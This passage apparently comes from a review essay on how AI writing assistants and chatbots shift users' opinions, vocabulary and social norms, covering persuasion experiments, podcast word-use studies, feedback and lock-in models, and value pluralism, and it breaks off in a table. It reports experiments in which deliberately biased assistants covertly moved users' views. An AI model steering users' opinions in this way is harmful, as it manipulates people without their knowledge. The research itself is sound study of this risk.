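The findings on perception support this argument. Readers saw assisted writers as more educated and fluent and trusted them more, and the weakest writing gained the most. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked in the bottom tenth for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those in the top tenth. Part of that difference would appear without assistance, because a paragraph that happens to get low ratings is usually followed by one that does better. But confidence ratings also varied less among assisted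 paragraphs, so the gap between writers probably did narrow.

This evidence is indirect, however. Röttger and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults without studying second-language speakers separately, and their readers were not making hiring decisions. Agarwal and colleagues studied people who mostly speak English as a second language and found that they wrote faster with assistance. But their style also moved towards American norms by more than corrected grammar can explain, and a job applicant may want correct English without wanting to sound American.

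The advantage may also shrink as more people use assistants. Röttger and colleagues suggest that some employers already distrust written applications and rely on other evidence, which may not favour the same applicants. For one person facing a prejudiced reader, the benefit can still be large, and it would be unreasonable to ask her to give it up to preserve linguistic variety. Changes she didn't ask for, such as making her opinion more extreme or her account of Diwali blander, are harder to defend. The reranking experiment suggests that, at least for political opinions, developers can't yet easily provide the polish without some of these unrequested changes.

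### From the text to the writer's own opinion

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether an opinionated writing assistant changes what people believe as well as what they write. They assigned 1,506 Americans to write about social media, either alone or with an assistant that favoured or criticised it. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effects on opinion were small (a Cohen's d of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but each came from a single piece of writing that took a few minutes.

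Few of the writers noticed the bias in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant found them unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Some people may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the fastest writers' text did shift most. But the text of people who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted too.

This experiment couldn't show whether people were persuaded by the arguments they read or by the act of writing with them. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, separates the two. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to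 favour the tests, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone. The suggestions moved opinions nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, and had a stronger effect than the list.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This result is less certain, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the average writer to begin with. But it fits the interviews, in which suggestions influenced what people wrote about even when they rejected the wording.

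In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not move. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

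It is still uncertain why writing with suggestions changes people's opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have written, or adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which finds that arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they hear from others. A writer who adds a personal example to a suggested claim is partly persuading herself. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the change in opinion may fade.

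All of these changes in writers' opinions came from deliberately biased assistants. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences that the assistant suggested took the intended side. Ordinary models are seldom so one-sided, but they aren't neutral. In the study of Swedish election topics, most of the models often took positions in the texts they wrote for voters. The ordinary models that Röttger and colleagues tested instead made people seem more extreme in opinions they already held. If self-persuasion works as Bhat and colleagues suggest, writers who approve a paragraph that overstates their view might come to hold that view more strongly. Researchers could check this by asking writers to rate their agreement again after approving the model's paragraph.

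## How model defaults could change a population's norms

A social norm depends on what people believe about one another, so an assistant can change one person's letter, or even her opinion, without changing what her community considers normal. Under the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a person wants to follow a social norm only because she believes that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them expect her to follow it too (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is very common but isn't a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

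A convention, such as British spelling, needs only the empirical expectation that others will follow it. A social norm usually requires something people might prefer to avoid, such as the effort of writing to a bereaved colleague.

A norm can survive after most people have stopped believing in it, because people can be wrong about what others think. In one study, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can also collapse quickly, because people differ in how many others must follow it before they will. Suppose 70 of the 100 members of a congregation write religious condolences, and some do so only while they believe that at least 65 others do. If ten of the 70 start sending secular letters drafted by an assistant, the number falls to 60. The members who needed 65 may then give up the custom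 too, although nobody's faith has changed.

### The steps from a default to a norm

For a model's default to become a norm, people would first have to encounter it often (exposure) and start using it themselves (imitation). Others would then revise their beliefs about what is usual and what people approve of (changed expectations). Their new writing would reflect those beliefs, and developers would train the next model on it (retraining). There is good evidence of exposure and fairly good evidence that people imitate models' words, but very little evidence on whether expectations change.

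Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. They corrected for mistakes made by AI-text detectors, using pages from before 2022 and texts of known origin to estimate the error rates.

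Nearly four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. AI text made up 27.5 per cent of the text on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the most connected. Because people probably spend more time on well-known sites, less than 24 per cent of what they read on the web may be AI text, though they also read it in emails and chatbot replies. The estimate also matters for retraining, since Common Crawl is a main source of training text. The amount of AI text that developers keep depends on their filters, and a filter that favours polished prose might keep a lot of it.

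*Tailored to you* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on changed expectations. After using chatbots for weeks, participants were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from them. Approval of telling chatbots intimate things increased most. These answers describe what participants themselves find acceptable, but a norm also requires beliefs about what others accept. The study compared the same people before and after, so publicity about chatbots during those weeks may explain part of the change.

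A model can also affect expectations directly, by telling people what others do. Someone who asks a chatbot what to write to a bereaved family abroad will rely on its account of that country's customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' answers with those of people in an international study, and finds that the models understate how much norms vary between cultures and get some of the variation wrong. If such answers make countries look more alike than they are, people may start to expect the wrong things of one another.

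People may be influenced more by what they see others do than by what they think others approve of. When the two conflict, people tend to do what others do, according to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), partly because nobody is likely to punish behaviour that everyone shares. Many similar letters could therefore weaken a custom that most people still say they support.

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

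Written text is poor evidence that people imitate chatbots' language, because a chatbot may have supplied the words. Two groups of researchers therefore studied conversations on podcasts, where people mostly choose their words as they speak.

In the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues analysed 824,634 episodes in English. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers and used a program to remove scripted ones. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT from a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They weighted these words so that the average followed the same course as the original word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then compared the word's later use with this baseline.

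Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the baseline (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). It was about 30 per cent above in education and business podcasts, 9 per cent above in a sample of all subjects, and 7 per cent below in sports podcasts. The word became less common from mid-2024. In the last six months of the data, the share was 15 per cent below the baseline in science and technology and 35 per cent below in the sample of all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their baselines.

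The pattern extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their baselines and eight became less common, although the change was clear for only 15 (13 increases and two decreases). When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier dates for ChatGPT's release, they found no similar rise. This makes ChatGPT the most likely cause, but it doesn't show whether speakers picked up the words from the chatbot, from text it had written or from other people.

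In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They looked for 34 words that models overuse and found 20 of them. Fourteen had become more common, five of them significantly ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant"). Six had become less common, including "realm" and "crucial", which fell significantly. Overall, use of the 20 words rose by about 23 per cent, while use of 87 of their synonyms rose by about 3 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

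In the smaller study, "delve" rose by 47 per cent, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the rise wasn't statistically significant because the word appeared only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards. The two studies therefore agree more closely than a comparison of their significance tests would suggest. The smaller study has two other weaknesses: "align" may have spread because podcasters were talking about aligning AI with human values, and Lex Fridman's programme supplied about a fifth of the earlier words but nearly a third of the later ones, so the mix of speakers changed.

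Anderson and colleagues leave open whether models caused the increase, since many of the words were spreading before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues account for earlier trends in their baselines, so their case for a causal effect is stronger. But neither study represents the general public. Podcast hosts who discuss technology were probably among the first heavy chatbot users, and the weak results for sports and for podcasts in general suggest the effect was much smaller elsewhere.

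Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a conversation with a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that varied its word for an object between players, calling it a "mug" with some and a "cup" with others, for example. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

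The researchers randomly assigned the word each player encountered, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the test came only minutes after the game, and the players might have gone back to their usual words by the next day. People also copy human partners to a similar degree. A chatbot may therefore influence each speaker no more than a person would, but a single model talks to a very large number of people. Yakura and colleagues illustrate the effect of such reach with a simulated network in which one speaker never changes its usage. When that speaker was connected to many others, its word spread much further than when it had an average position, even among people who had no contact with it.

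### A worked example of feedback

If people imitate a model and developers train the next model on what those people write, a small majority could grow. Suppose that 60 per cent of condolence letters say "healing takes time" and the other 40 per cent say "things will get easier". The odds of the first phrase are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a base model that copies this text has the same odds. If raters also prefer the first phrase 60 to 40 and β is 1, tuning multiplies the odds by another 1.5. The tuned model's odds are then 2.25, so it uses the first phrase 69.2 per cent of the time.

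If people now take a tenth of their usage from the model and keep the rest as it was, their share becomes

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 69.2 = 60.9 per cent.

The next model learns from text with a share of 60.9 per cent and squares those odds, which brings its own share to 70.9 per cent and people's to 61.9. If h is people's share, written as a fraction, each round of retraining gives

new h = 0.9h + 0.1 · h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

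After 20 rounds, the phrase accounts for 86 per cent of people's usage, although nobody decided it was better. Changing one assumption can slow or stop the process.

| Assumption | Share after 1 round (%) | Share after 20 rounds (%) | Where it settles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60.9 | 86.2 | 100 |
| The model repeats people's usage without amplifying it | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Developers never retrain the model | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
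| People take another tenth of their usage from old letters, where the share is always 60% | 60.9 | 72.2 | 75.0 |

Imitation alone therefore isn't enough to change anything, because people who imitate a model that copies them exactly only repeat their own habits. A backlash could also stop the process. If one in 50 people who used the phrase dropped it each round because it sounded like a chatbot, the backlash would remove about 1.2 points from its share in the first round, more than the 0.9 that imitation had added. Competition between models could stop it too. If half of what people imitated came from a second model that used the phrase only 50.8 per cent of the time, the two models would average 60 per cent and the share would not change.

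The real numbers are unknown, and the most important one to measure is how much of their usage people take from models. Old text may also be a weaker anchor than the table suggests. Researchers who worry that models will deteriorate when trained on other models' output have hoped that human writing would keep the models varied. Yakura and colleagues point out that this writing is no longer independent if models have influenced its writers.

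### Old values in a changing society

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) raises the concern that a model stays the same while society changes. Social movements create new norms and new ways of describing events. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and revisited articles about earlier cases. A model trained before that work would describe the same events in the older way. The paper calls this risk "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Movements that the press ignores, or covers only when there is violence, may be missing or distorted even in a new model's training text.

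This argument relied partly on Bender and colleagues' view that retraining models often enough would probably be too expensive, even for large companies. Companies now release new versions several times a year, and many chatbots can search the web, so a model is less likely to be years out of date. However, old text stays in a training collection when new text is added, and a recent movement may still be a very small part of it.

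Frequent retraining lets a model follow changes that people have started, but it also has a drawback, because the model learns from its own influence. In the worked example, a model that developers never retrain pulls people towards 69.2 per cent and no further, while one that they keep retraining pulls them almost to 100 per cent.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider personal assistants that learn the values of each user. In this mathematical model from Google DeepMind, V stands for a user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. The assistant updates its estimate by

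new M = (1 − λ)M + λV,

where λ is the speed at which it learns. The assistant in turn pulls the user's values towards its estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. If λ is 0.05 and the user has just changed her mind, then even if she holds to her new view, the estimate will have moved only 40 per cent of the way after ten updates. Until it catches up, the assistant draws her back towards what she used to think.

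In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant whose influence stayed at a fixed strength made users slow to adapt when their society changed, and a more adaptive assistant reduced the problem. A user and assistant who agree closely can also reinforce each other's trust while both diverge from everyone else. These results depend on the assumption that each society has a best set of values for its circumstances and that people benefit by moving towards it. By that measure, someone who resists an unjust custom is badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary and say they are making no ethical claims. The lock-in in these simulations ties people to their own past values, which would slow change without necessarily making people more alike.

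### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, while the alternatives shrink or vanish. Its hypothesis is that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

They begin with a mathematical model in which people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many dying patients would choose euthanasia if it were legal. Each person keeps collecting evidence of her own. She tells the language model what she believes, and it combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what she said earlier, so she counts her own belief twice and becomes too confident. She passes this confidence on to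 the model in the next round. If confidence grows this way faster than new evidence arrives, early errors become permanent. With N − 1 people and one language model, this happens when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

λ₁ is the model's trust in each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the model's. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a trust of 1 means treating it as just as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, the group locks in a false belief if both kinds of trust are greater than 0.1.

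That threshold is easy to reach because it assumes that the model adds up the confidence of all its users. If the model averaged them instead, so that each of the 100 people counted for a hundredth, λ₂ would have to be above 1, meaning that people would have to trust the model's belief more than their own. The mathematics also assumes that the model's only information is what its users say, and that people don't talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in, but that their relative strength is unknown. The result concerns a quantity with a true value, so it is harder to apply to disagreements about whether euthanasia is permissible, and harder still to apply to the choice between two phrases.

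The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 agents, all copies of the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, repeatedly consulted an authority that had information about the agents' beliefs. On all four topics, including whether a falling population is good for young people, the agents' beliefs converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model are likely to react alike and the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority.

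Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how varied these concepts were, counting two closely related ideas as less varied than two unrelated ones. Over the year, the concepts in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied on the main measure.

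They also checked whether the trend turned abruptly when the site switched to a new version, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

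Feedback is only one possible reason for the change. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities and style as well as its human training data, and people may use it for different tasks. The analysis can show that a change coincided with the new version, but not that the new version had learned its users' earlier beliefs.

Less varied messages are also weak evidence that people's values have become fixed. People's messages to a chatbot depend on what they want done. If many users ask about the same election, their messages will contain similar concepts even if they vote for different parties. Lock-in also requires that beliefs be hard to change, which a year of messages can't show. A better test would be to survey the same people repeatedly, vary how much they use a chatbot, and see whether the heavier users respond less to contrary evidence.

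### Backlash, competition and more varied answers

The decline of "delve" is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that only strengthens itself. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints in spring 2024, about when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2024 and early 2025. But *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "underscore", a less famous word, kept rising in 2025 while "delve" declined. It suggests that authors may have become more careful, switched to different models or used models that companies had adjusted.

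If authors avoid "delve" because they expect readers to look down on it, they are following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, one that works against the model's default. Yakura and colleagues warn of a possible new stigma, in which readers take such words as a sign of low skill or uncritical use of AI. It could fall on second-language writers who rely on a chatbot for formal English. A backlash also requires people to notice the habit, as they did with "delve" once it became famous, but hardly anyone in the picture game noticed "mug".

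Widespread use of models doesn't necessarily make a field's writing more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction between 1982 and 2026. The vocabulary became more varied, and words typical of chatbots peaked around 2024 and then declined. The prose became denser and harder to read, but this trend began before ChatGPT was released. Papers could still converge by all drawing on the same large vocabulary, so the share of phrasing they have in common is a more direct test. That share rose from 2021 but had returned to its historical level by 2026.

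Competition between models could also limit the effect of any one default. Models from different companies share many of their favourite words, but not all, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models helps prevent knowledge from narrowing. This protection is probably weaker for values, because leading models from different companies gave very similar answers to the Swiss voting questionnaire. Switching models may therefore change a user's vocabulary more than the opinions she encounters.

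Models' answers have also become more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models released since late 2022 about 155 topics, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity score is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A set of four equally common claims has a score of 4. If one claim accounts for 97 per cent of occurrences and the other three for 1 per cent each, the score is about 1.2, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim. Scores rose with newer models in every family except Qwen, with especially large increases for Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

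Every model still scored lower than the top 40 results of a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, about 16 per cent below the search's score of at least 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7 per cent less varied, but 18.7 per cent is how much more varied the search results were. The announcement also warns of "knowledge collapse", while the study presents the rise since 2022 as evidence against the most pessimistic predictions.

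Answers were more varied when models could consult web pages, but Wright and colleagues caution that this advantage could disappear if AI text comes to dominate those pages. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The results are good evidence that models needn't become more uniform over time. But the study counts factual claims, and a model could make many different claims in support of one position, so the results don't show that the values in the answers have become more varied.

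### From words to values

Anderson and colleagues use "seep-in" to describe how a word can enter someone's speech through repeated exposure, even if she would not have chosen it. They worry that political and social beliefs could spread the same way. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) go further and argue that models draw people into a loop that narrows their language, their perspectives and eventually their reasoning.

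Evidence about how models spread words is a poor guide to whether they will spread values. A player who says "mug" because the chatbot did loses nothing, but someone who came to accept euthanasia would have to reject reasons she used to find convincing, and might then disagree with her family or church. People also defend their values when challenged, which they seldom do for their choice of words. Values should therefore spread more slowly than words, but a much smaller shift in values could matter more, because values can change the law or how people treat one another.

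Studies that measure opinions directly are better evidence than studies of word use. Opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' views, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgment after a short conversation were still present two weeks later. But in these studies, the researchers had set up the AI to influence people. The studies of "delve" involve ordinary models and large populations, but they measure only word use. None of this research has shown that the values in a model's ordinary answers have changed what a population expects or approves of.

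Studying words that carry a value could help connect the two kinds of evidence. If models prefer "assisted dying" to "assisted suicide", or the reverse, researchers could use the podcast method to find out whether speakers have adopted the same preference. They could then survey listeners about which term they expect others to use and which they think others would object to, to see whether expectations have changed too.

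## Whose values and language a model should reflect

People who agree about whose values a model's answers match may still disagree about whether that is a problem. Some think a model should reflect the values of whoever is using it, others those of the whole population, and others the right values, even if few people hold them. Two questions help to test these positions. The first, about values, is whether euthanasia should be legal. The second, about wording, is which variety of English a model should write in when it has to choose between "colour" and "color", or when a user writes in African American English.

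### Why no default is neutral

A model asked about euthanasia can argue for it, argue against it, present both sides or decline to answer. Presenting both sides isn't neutral, because it treats the question as open, and people who regard euthanasia as murder think it is closed. Hardly anyone wants a balanced discussion of whether slavery was acceptable. A developer who asks for balance on contested questions therefore has to decide which questions are contested, and that decision depends partly on values. Declining to answer isn't neutral either, because it is hardest on people who have no doctor or priest to ask. A model also can't write in English without choosing a variety of it.

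No default is perfectly neutral, but some are more partial than others, so the lack of a neutral option is a poor reason to choose a one-sided one. A summary of each side's best reasons favours one side much less than a speech arguing for that side does, even if the summary has to call the act either "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide".

### The user or the population

A user has the strongest claim to have a model reflect her values when the text will go out under her own name. If she wants help with a letter opposing euthanasia, it should state her opinion as strongly as she holds it. Her claim is weaker when she asks what she ought to think, because she may not have a view yet, and repeating one she does have would not help her test it. The answer may also affect someone else, such as a frail father whose treatment she is helping to decide.

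Few parties have a stronger claim than the user to decide a model's wording, because her choice of spelling or dialect wrongs nobody and she usually knows her readers. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar approach (OpenAI, 2025). A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI preferred to make as many instructions as possible this easy to override, to avoid being paternalistic. But many users express no preference, so they get the default.

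For those users, a model could express views in proportion to how many people in a population hold them. If 60 per cent of people would permit euthanasia, the model would support it in 60 per cent of its answers on the subject. This gives every person's view the same weight, but somebody has to choose the population, and Swiss, American and world opinion would give different proportions. A majority can also be wrong, particularly about the rights of a minority, and the number of people who hold a view doesn't by itself justify it.

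Proportional answers can also suit fewer people than a single default does. Suppose that 60 per cent of mourners want a secular condolence and 40 per cent a religious one. A model that always gives the secular reply suits 60 per cent of them. If the model instead picks a reply at random in those proportions, the share of people who get the reply they want is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Members of the religious minority now get the reply they want 40 per cent of the time instead of never, but more people overall get the wrong reply.

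Spelling is a convention, so it is most useful for a model to follow the one that readers of a given text already use. Varying spelling in proportion to readership makes little sense. If a third of a model's readers were British and it wrote "colour" in a third of its sentences, the inconsistency would annoy readers.

### Fair agreement, correct values and open declarations

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory. He discusses three ways to look for them. The first is to find values that many traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's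 views by voting or a similar procedure.

Behind the veil of ignorance, a person wouldn't know whether she will be a patient in agony who wants to die or a frail one whose relatives want her to die. She would probably want a model to explain the law accurately, give the reasons on both sides and never press a sick person towards death. People on both sides of the debate could accept those rules, but the rules don't settle whether euthanasia should be legal. Fair agreement seems more useful for deciding how a model should handle a dispute than for deciding which side is right. Even then, people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. Ziems and colleagues note that themes such as privacy and justice recur in discussions of AI, while views differ widely on how to put them into practice.

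Others think a model should hold the correct values, regardless of who else holds them. A moral realist can take this literally, and other people can read "correct" as "best supported by reasons". On this view, if the case for permitting euthanasia is better, the model should say so, even to people who disagree. This is attractive where the reasons are overwhelming, as they are against slavery. But people who have studied euthanasia for decades reach opposite conclusions, and a developer who feels certain ought to be able to explain what those who disagree have missed. The position gives almost no guidance on choosing between "colour" and "color", since both spellings are correct.

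A developer might also choose any values it likes and declare them openly. A church could offer a chatbot that opposes euthanasia, and its users would know its position, much as readers know a newspaper's politics. This works only if the declaration is accurate and users have real alternatives. Both are doubtful at present, because models don't always follow their makers' guidelines and the leading models answered the Swiss voting questionnaire very similarly. Developers also can't declare a habit they haven't noticed, such as the goblins in OpenAI's models.

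### When a poor match is not an injustice

Surveys find that models' answers match the views of some groups much less closely than others. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on the survey questions. Training a model to better match the views of people who think a husband may hit his wife, for example, would be a mistake. Some of the gap between models and religious respondents may come from questions about same-sex couples and the treatment of women. Someone who supports equal rights on those questions has no reason to want that part of the gap closed.

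She should still object if the model gives religious users worse help, for instance with a plan for fasting during Ramadan. Treating groups unequally needs a justification, even when the model's values don't have to resemble every group's equally.

A poor match between a model's values and a group's values is harder to defend where several views are reasonable. Someone who gives up a promotion to look after her parents and someone who takes it may both have good reasons. If models consistently advise taking the promotion, they disadvantage people who would put their parents first, without correcting any error. A poor match can also be a sign that the developer has missed something. Many disabled people oppose euthanasia because they fear pressure to die, and they may know more about that pressure than the people who write a company's guidelines.

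The usual reply to the argument from correct values is that a narrow group would decide what is correct. A few dozen employees wrote the guidelines for ChatGPT, and one person wrote most of Claude's. Ziems and colleagues add that when people label data by hand, a project manager or paying client often decides which values they should put first. Such groups have been confident and wrong before. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a model that followed the best expert opinion of 1960 would have told gay users that they were ill. A similar error would reach far more people today if a single company's model repeated it in every conversation.

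This is a strong argument for modesty, but it doesn't show that every view deserves equal representation. A small group can be right, as the early movement to abolish slavery was. The argument also applies to the rival positions, because somebody has to choose whose opinions count, design the deliberation or decide what users may override. Developers should therefore publish their reasons, let outsiders challenge them, and have the model take sides only where the case is very strong. People will disagree about which cases qualify, but most would say that neither side's case on euthanasia comes close.

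### Whether wording needs a different answer

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety in a model's answers depends on the task. A person with severe chronic pain should always get the same verified facts and the same warnings about dangerous doses, but should also hear about a range of treatments. On questions of fact, answers can safely differ in wording, but differences in meaning are errors. Similarly, two programs with very different code can be equally correct if they do the same thing when they run.

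The same reasoning supports treating wording separately from values. A model can use the words each person prefers without telling anyone anything false, but if it gives two people the different answers they prefer on euthanasia, at least one of them may end up with a worse view than she could have had. The user's preference should normally decide the wording, as long as her readers will understand it.

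Speakers of African American English don't all want the same thing from a model. Some find it hurtful when a model corrects their dialect, and some distrust a chatbot that uses it. A reasonable default would be for the model to leave a user's own sentences in her dialect unless she asks for a change, and to reply to her in plain standard English until she asks for something else.

This answer has two weaknesses. Words such as "cruel" and "assisted suicide" carry values, so a model can't treat the choice to use them as a matter of taste. And a language loses variety through many small choices that may each be sensible for the person making them, such as a job applicant's use of polished standard English. Developers are better placed than individual users to help, for instance by having editing tools change only what the user asked. But the attempts to stop writing assistants from distorting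 opinions suggest that such restraint can be hard to achieve and unpopular.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralism is the aim of having a model serve or represent people with conflicting values, instead of one group or an average. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable. Asked about euthanasia, the model would describe the main positions and the reasons for them. This suits people who want to think a question through, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a grieving person may not want a survey of approaches to grief. The method also doesn't suit choices of wording, because someone who asks for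 an email usually wants one version, not several in different dialects.

A steerable model adopts an outlook or style when a user asks for it. It could explain euthanasia as a Catholic theologian would, or reply in Nigerian Pidgin. Steering gives users the most control and works equally well for values and wording. But users who don't know what to ask for still get the default.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Researchers simulating a survey need this, and a writer who wants unpredictable characters might too. But one person asking one question gets an answer drawn at random, as in the draw that suited 52 per cent of mourners.

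According to Sorensen, the usual instruction training makes a model harder to steer towards a particular person's judgments, less varied when a question has many valid answers, and worse at matching a population. Base models do better on steering and matching but are poor at following instructions. Sorensen's own training method, which uses more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary, improves both, so developers may not have to choose between a useful assistant and a pluralistic one. Dhingra observes that current models tend to put several perspectives into one answer and give much the same answer every time, which is closest to the Overton form.

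### Asking one model for four different answers

To learn what different people want, developers have to show them replies that differ. The usual method is to draw several replies from the model independently. If a model gives a religious condolence 4 per cent of the time, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15.

A rater would have to read 23 such replies to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a religious one.

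Zhang and colleagues found a solution that needs fewer resources. They asked a single model to write four replies at once and told it that the four should "represent diverse values". After writing a secular reply, the model is less likely to write another, an effect the researchers call negatively correlated sampling. On everyday requests, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, averaged across models, and the share with at least one reply expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The instruction didn't mention either kind of value. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably make the values more varied.

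The researchers then tested whether models could learn more from the varied replies. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset that focuses on conversations about values, and built three versions of the training data. One had replies Llama 3.3 had written independently, one had PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one had sets of replies Llama 3.3 had written together. In each version, GPT-4o marked the reply that best expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers used these choices to train two Llama models with supervised fine-tuning and two forms of preference learning. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model expressed the value better than the original.

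Models trained on replies written together won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, while those trained on independent replies won only slightly more often than chance, even when the replies came from 21 models. The improvement also held for secular and self-expression values, which models already favour. This is good evidence that the replies raters choose from, and not just the raters, limit what preference learning can teach.

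This is weaker evidence that religious or traditional people would be happier with the result. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the trained models, so the models may have learned to sound traditional to GPT-4o. In tests, its choices matched human labels on 86 per cent of comparisons about tradition and 78 per cent of those about survival and self-expression. A "traditional" reply written on request also depends on how the model portrays traditional people, which may be a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend releasing a model tuned to any one of these values.

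### More varied raters

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices. The table uses their figures to compare it with two earlier datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Comparisons not in English | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 1 |
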